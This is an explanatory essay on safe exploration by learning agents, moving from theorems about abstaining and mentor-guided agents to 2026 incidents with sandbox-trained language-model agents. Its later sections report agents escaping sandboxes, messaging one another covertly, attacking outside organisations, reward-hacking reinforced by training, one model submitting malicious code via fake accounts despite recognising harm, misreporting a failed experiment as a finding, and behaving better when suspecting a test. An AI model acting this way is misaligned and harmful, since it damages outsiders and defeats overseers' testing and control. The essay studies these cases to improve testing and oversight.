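In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Plaut combine similarity with a fallback for an agent that has nobody to ask. At each step, the agent can abstain and earn 0, or commit to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. The policy works in a familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

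They prove that such an agent needs to be cautious, because an agent that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution is not always enough. Suppose the agent will face T situations, all at a distance T from the familiar one. In one possible world committing always earns 1, and in another it loses LT − 1 each time. Always abstaining forgoes T in the good world, but committing even once risks losing about LT in the bad one. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, except that the agent can avoid the loss by always abstaining, which earns it nothing.

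The algorithm does better when not every situation is so strange. It always abstains beyond a distance of ln T from the familiar situation, where T is the number of steps the agent will take. For a million steps, that distance is about 14 units. The algorithm divides the region within that distance into small cubes and commits in each one until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The agent still makes mistakes inside the region, but the similarity assumption limits how bad each one can be.

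### Someone to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent never sees how well its own actions turn out and learns only from the mentor's answers.

They also proved that access to a mentor is not enough in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides a line into sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent acts a million times and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance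 of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy is simple enough for an agent to learn in a setting where mistakes do no lasting harm. The agent acts alone when the mentor has approved the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

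In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended this result to an agent that also has to earn rewards, in a world with unlimited situations and no resets. Its average reward approaches the mentor's, but the number of questions it asks grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The table shows what this implies if we ignore constant factors, though those factors could make the true shares quite different.

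| Features | Share of steps with a question, over 1 million steps | Over 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 50 | 87% | 82% |

A camera image has thousands of features, so a robot that used this method on raw images would ask questions almost constantly. Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting from existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions.

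A newer design makes the agent wary of anything new. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which initially believes rewards could be as low as −L. Once it regularly earns high rewards, it sees little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. If L is 100 and the agent usually earns 0.9, it will reject a scheme that promises 1 if it thinks the chance of getting −100 instead is above about 1 in 1,000. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below, and at random times that become less frequent.

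Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time. They also prove that when the agent acts on its own, it doesn't cause any simply describable kind of event that a mentor hasn't caused first. The mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the Atari agents' human supervisors had to recognise every dangerous one. But the agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly, and the guarantee may not cover a catastrophe that takes a long description.

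### How small risks add up

"Safe" means different things in these guarantees. A limit on expected harm treats 100 accidents that each cause 1 unit of harm the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that causes 100,000. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues point out that it also lets safe moments offset dangerous ones, so they trained part of their system to estimate how close to failure the worst moment ahead would be, instead of adding up the harm.

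A low probability of harm at every step is a stricter standard, but small risks still add up, as they did with an imperfect supervisor. If r_t is the chance of a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding one for T steps is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_T).

The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe.

| Risk at step t | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
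|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 / t | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| 0.01 / t² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The agent in the second row becomes safer at every step, but its risk falls too slowly, so it is certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs forever. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk to approach zero, while most learning theory requires only the average loss to do so.

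A guarantee that covers a whole run avoids this problem, but the risk still adds up across many agents. If each robot has a 1% chance of ever entering danger, a company that releases 1,000 of them should expect about ten to do so. Guaranteeing zero harm requires certainty at every step. No finite amount of noisy evidence can provide that certainty, so the agent has to start with it or get it from a mentor who is never wrong.

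### Worst cases and the real world

The worst cases in these proofs are artificial. Real dangers rarely depend on whether someone has tried an action exactly 1,000 times, and what is safe in one place is usually a clue to what is safe nearby. An engineer could fairly argue that a theorem about every computable world has little bearing on a warehouse robot, since gravity is the same throughout the warehouse. The drone experiment relied on this kind of regularity, since a drone that can recover in one part of a room can generally recover in another.

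But regularity helps an agent only if the agent knows about it. Plaut and colleagues note that without their similarity assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a mentor whose policy is simple. People learn much of what they know about these regularities from their parents. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. The child is supposed to grow up knowing which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

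The reply seems right, though it makes the theorems less discouraging. They show what designers have to supply, and designers can often supply it, so the theorems don't imply that robots will fail in warehouses.

The harder problem is that regularities may fail exactly where the danger is. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a better description would treat the two spots as very different. That is true, but whoever wrote the description would already need to know about the jump. Two commands that differ by one letter in a directory name may look almost identical to an agent, though one deletes a temporary folder and the other deletes the only copy of someone's work.

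### Testing what the agent knows

For a list of things to avoid, the main worry is what the list leaves out. Incident records can help to estimate this. If 200 recorded incidents include six that are each the only one of their kind, there is roughly a 3% chance that the next incident will be of a kind nobody has recorded. (This is the Good–Turing estimate, which assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones.)

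Testers should try a fallback from thousands of difficult starting points. They should check each trained safety policy separately, because policies trained by the same method for the balancing cart differed greatly. They should look hardest at situations where the program's danger estimates disagree with one another, since Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found strong disagreement shortly before a typical failure.

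Similarity is the hardest assumption to confirm. One steep measured change is enough to show that L is too small, but no number of measurements can show that it is large enough. A robot that measures its safety margin every metre could miss a cliff edge between two measurements. Designers therefore need either a physical reason why the margin can't change faster than L allows or a deliberate search for places where it does.

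If the agent can ask a mentor for help, testers need to know how often it fails to ask when it should, and how often the mentor is wrong. The mentor could review a random sample of the steps on which the agent acted alone. If 3,000 reviewed steps included no dangerous action, the 3/n rule would imply that such actions probably occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 steps. That could still mean up to 1,000 dangerous actions in a million steps, so testers should also put unfamiliar dangers in a simulator and count how often the agent acts without asking.

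## Software agents trained in closed environments and released into open ones

A software agent can practise on a real computer that nobody depends on, whereas pilots practise in an imitation of an aircraft. A command that deletes a folder on the practice computer does exactly what it would do on a customer's machine, but no one needs the folder. Software agents should therefore have less trouble with the reality gap than robots do. However, the practice computer lacks other people, with their unsaved work, their passwords and their views about what the agent may access.

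### Practice in a sandbox

These agents are language models. To train one by trial and error, developers write a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and set it up in a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it ends the attempt. A checking program then tests the result and gives a reward, say 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Each new attempt starts in a fresh copy of the sandbox.

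In a common form of this training, the agent makes k attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average:

advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k

Training makes the agent more likely to repeat choices from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat choices from attempts with a negative one. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

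Training in closed environments suits code and mathematics well. A wrong proof or a broken program wastes only computing time, and a program can check an answer far faster than the agent can find one, as AlphaProof's proof checker did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. We would expect this pattern if agents learn most where answers are easiest to check, though the two benchmarks may simply differ in difficulty.

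The checking program also determines what counts as a mistake. If it tests only whether the repaired program runs, an agent that deletes someone's notes while making the repair still gets the full reward. Developers can plant notes and check that the agent hasn't deleted them, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6, but only if they anticipate the problem.

Websites are harder to copy than computers, so some researchers use a language model to simulate a website's responses. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained agents on responses generated by a model, which also judged whether the agent had succeeded. On WebArena, a benchmark made of working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum, these agents did over 30% better than agents trained by other methods. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but expensive,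 agents trained only on simulated responses did about as well as agents trained in the environment itself. Some further training in the real environment improved them again.

WebArena's websites are themselves copies, closed off from the live web, so the experiment shows only that skill can transfer from an imagined website to a copied one. The live web also has sites that change suddenly and people who respond to what the agent does.

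### Results on ordinary work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested agents on work its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong graded six models by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met it on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed the gap. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

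Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, in an earlier round, agents did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that need judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Claude Fable 5.1 included too much information for the graphic to be readable. But Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

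Agents are also improving quickly at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which human judges find an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's share rose from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, so customers would still have rejected about five projects in six.

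### Whether real feedback is what they lack

Agents may be weak in these areas because nobody has written a program that can check their work. A test can show whether code runs, but not whether a chart is clear or which of twelve results matters most, so agents get little practice with feedback on these tasks. This would fit Silver and Sutton's argument that agents need to learn from the results of their own actions.

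Some of the failures don't fit this explanation. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent had real feedback on its own action but misread it, reporting those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents could run as many real experiments as several thousand dollars of computing time would buy. They had to discover a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. The agents had access to more feedback than many human researchers get, and it harmed nobody, but they achieved little with it.

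Real results seem to help agents find errors. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories carried out experiments and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. Of the first laboratory's 62 agents, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas.

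However, these results concern feedback during a task, after the agents' training had ended. A junior researcher who mistakes a setup error for a discovery will hear about it from a colleague and probably remember, but the agent will make the same mistake the next day unless someone writes the lesson down for it or trains it again. So the failures could still come from a lack of feedback on judgement during training, even though the agents had plenty of feedback when they failed.

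Researchers could test this by training three copies of a model on the same thousand past research projects. One copy would get no feedback on which findings it called important, one would get experts' opinions, and one would get the results of later attempts to repeat the work. If expert opinion improved the model's choices on new projects as much as the later results did, people who had read the records could provide the missing feedback. If neither helped, the problem would lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the model weighs evidence against its own first idea. This is a serious possibility because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

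None of these explanations requires the agent to harm anyone. A misjudged key finding wastes a reader's time, but an editor can point it out before publication. Agents can cause harm when they act on systems outside the sandbox, which happened several times in 2026.

### Leaks during training and testing

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet.

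One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed a set of records. For those seven months, neither the agent nor its developer received any feedback from the harm. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed environment on their own and reached the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. OpenAI attributes most of this to an unreleased research model, which was running with reduced safeguards.

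The behaviour had begun during training. In May and June, agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related system failure in July did not realise how much it mattered.

OpenAI's account also suggests why a sealed environment can teach an agent to break out. The company found that attempts at elaborate cheating became more common during one training run, and that training then reinforced them. The advantage formula shows how this can happen. Suppose eight agents attempt an impossible task. Seven try honestly and score 0, while one cheats to get the answer and scores 1. The cheating attempt has an advantage of +0.875, and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.125. Training on that task can then strengthen only cheating, unless a checker notices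 it or rewards the agent for saying that the task can't be done.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, some for days, but wrongly thought the checking program would also require proof of how they had found them. They kept attacking Hugging Face, which did not raise their scores. One agent described its actions as "arguably unauthorized" but continued anyway.

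OpenAI had another leak in September, when a research model that had not been released to customers gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains these models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company gave as its reasons the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of the internet.

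OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. An agent is therefore likely to be least careful when it explores most. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the first version of the new boundary. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate.

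Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's models now use a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. This limits what they can learn. An agent can read what somebody once wrote on a stored page, but the page doesn't respond if the agent fills in a form wrongly or writes a rude message. The agent gets feedback on its own actions only where developers have built something that reacts.

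In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. This incident is harder to classify as a case of training, testing or use. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

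### The UK test of July 2026

In the best-studied leak, the testers had deliberately left internet access on. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

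Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it could be defended on the grounds that it thought they were part of the exercise and would have stopped if it had been better informed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that defence by adding facts to the summary of earlier work that the model was using just before the attack. The added facts suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then carried on in a simulated version of the internet.

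With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task, but its attack rate did not fall. With 16, it still attacked in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

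The model could therefore give the right answer and then act against it, like the airline pilot who kept saying "get the nose down" without doing it. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in circumstances where their answers to questions described attacking as harmful, so a test made up only of questions would have missed the problem in all of these models.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files too. The faulty inferences the researchers found all led to conclusions that let it continue. They suspect that its training had favoured finishing the task, but they had no access to the details.

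### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. This matters because nearly all the evidence about an agent's conduct comes from tests. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, developers can train and measure it in a sandbox, get excellent results, and learn little about what it will do when it thinks the stakes are real. Stall training has a similar problem when pilots know the stall is coming, though pilots can usually tell a passenger flight from an exercise.

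Suspicion can also cause a test to overstate how often a model misbehaves. A model that thinks its target isn't real may attack because it expects no one to be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore distinguish between a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated, which may misbehave more often as a result, and one that thinks somebody is testing its alignment (whether it acts as intended and keeps to its limits), which may misbehave less often.

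GPT-6 Astra's results show how much this can confuse the findings. In a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. But in 100 simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran on eight models, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs and Sol in only 7%. Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were made up. We can't tell from either test whether it would have attacked a real maintainer.

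In the same 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

The trend has continued with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Compared with other recent Claude models, it also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that, in a separate test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be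 in an alignment evaluation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why models released after Mythos 5 behaved better. One explanation is that improved training has made the models more careful, and the other is that they have become better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

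Some evidence supports the first interpretation. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back from an attack, they mainly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles. But a model might give the same reasons if it suspects that an examiner is reading them.

The numbers alone can't decide between the readings. If a model suspects a test in a share s of its runs, then

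observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × u,

where a is its rate of misconduct when it suspects a test and u is its rate when it doesn't. Suppose s was 96% in the weakened sandbox too, which nobody has reported. A model with an a of 1.6% and a u of 39% would then score 3.1% overall. In other words, Mythos 5.2 could have got its good result without being any better than Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing. It could equally have got it with a u of 3.1%.

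### Telling the two readings apart

The simplest check is to look only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. Twenty such runs would help distinguish between the two values of u, since we would expect about eight cases of misconduct if u were 39% and probably none or one if it were 3%. But the model voiced suspicion in 96% of runs, so testers would need about 500 runs to get twenty without it. These runs may also be unusual, for example because they ended early, and a model can suspect something without writing it down.

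A better test would vary the model's suspicion and keep the task the same. Testers could rebuild real jobs from customers' records, with permission, and compare the model's conduct in them with its conduct in ordinary artificial scenarios. If misconduct rose as the scenarios became more convincing, awareness of being tested would be part of the explanation. Researchers could also try to suppress the internal activity that accompanies suspicion and see whether conduct gets worse, though they would have to check that they hadn't damaged something else. Telling the model that everything is real would be a poor test. Mythos 5 received 16 such hints and still attacked.

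Monitoring real use would provide the most direct evidence. Mythos 5's rate in the sandbox test was about 13 times that of Mythos 5.2. If unauthorised actions per million real tasks showed a similar drop, the improvement would be hard to attribute to test-taking, provided that the customers and their tasks had not changed much. A much smaller drop would strongly support the second reading.

Some models also say that they are in a simulation when they are working for real customers. A model that always suspected it was being tested might behave well everywhere, but this safety would be fragile because the model could also decide that a real person was a character in an exercise, as Mythos 5 did.

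### Gradual release and who bears the risk

Developers can't learn everything from sealed environments, so they release models in stages and learn from each. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the process into research, internal use by staff and external use by customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and, over the following days, to paying users generally. Programs check its reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, which they stop automatically. The agent is practising in live use, supervised by programs that can keep up with it but may miss kinds of misconduct their designers did not foresee.

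Developers can also replay errors from live use in a sandbox. OpenAI did this with a small set of episodes in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, adding new safeguards for the replay. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and what they missed was minor. One real error can therefore be used for many harmless trials, much as NASA used its early flights to correct its ground simulators. But results on known episodes are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work on new ones.

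Releasing an agent to early customers for a few days can catch common faults, but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose 500 people each give an agent 20 tasks a day, and it makes a serious error once in 100,000 tasks. The group will see about one serious error every ten days, so a three-day first stage has only a 26% chance of revealing any. If the developer then releases the agent to ten million people who use it at the same rate, it will make about 2,000 serious errors a day. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tasks without a serious error, which would take the first group a month.

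The people in the early stages have usually agreed to take part. Staff know they are using a new model, and an organisation with early access can keep it away from important systems. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked had not agreed to take part, and neither had Hugging Face or the Australian government. A patient operated on by a trainee at least has a surgeon in the room who is responsible for the outcome.

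Developers get most of the benefit from these incidents, since they can use the lessons to build and sell better models. Outsiders bear part of the harm and may not know it happened. If developers had to tell the people affected within days and pay for the damage, they would have a stronger reason to find such errors in the sandbox first, and those people could change their passwords sooner.
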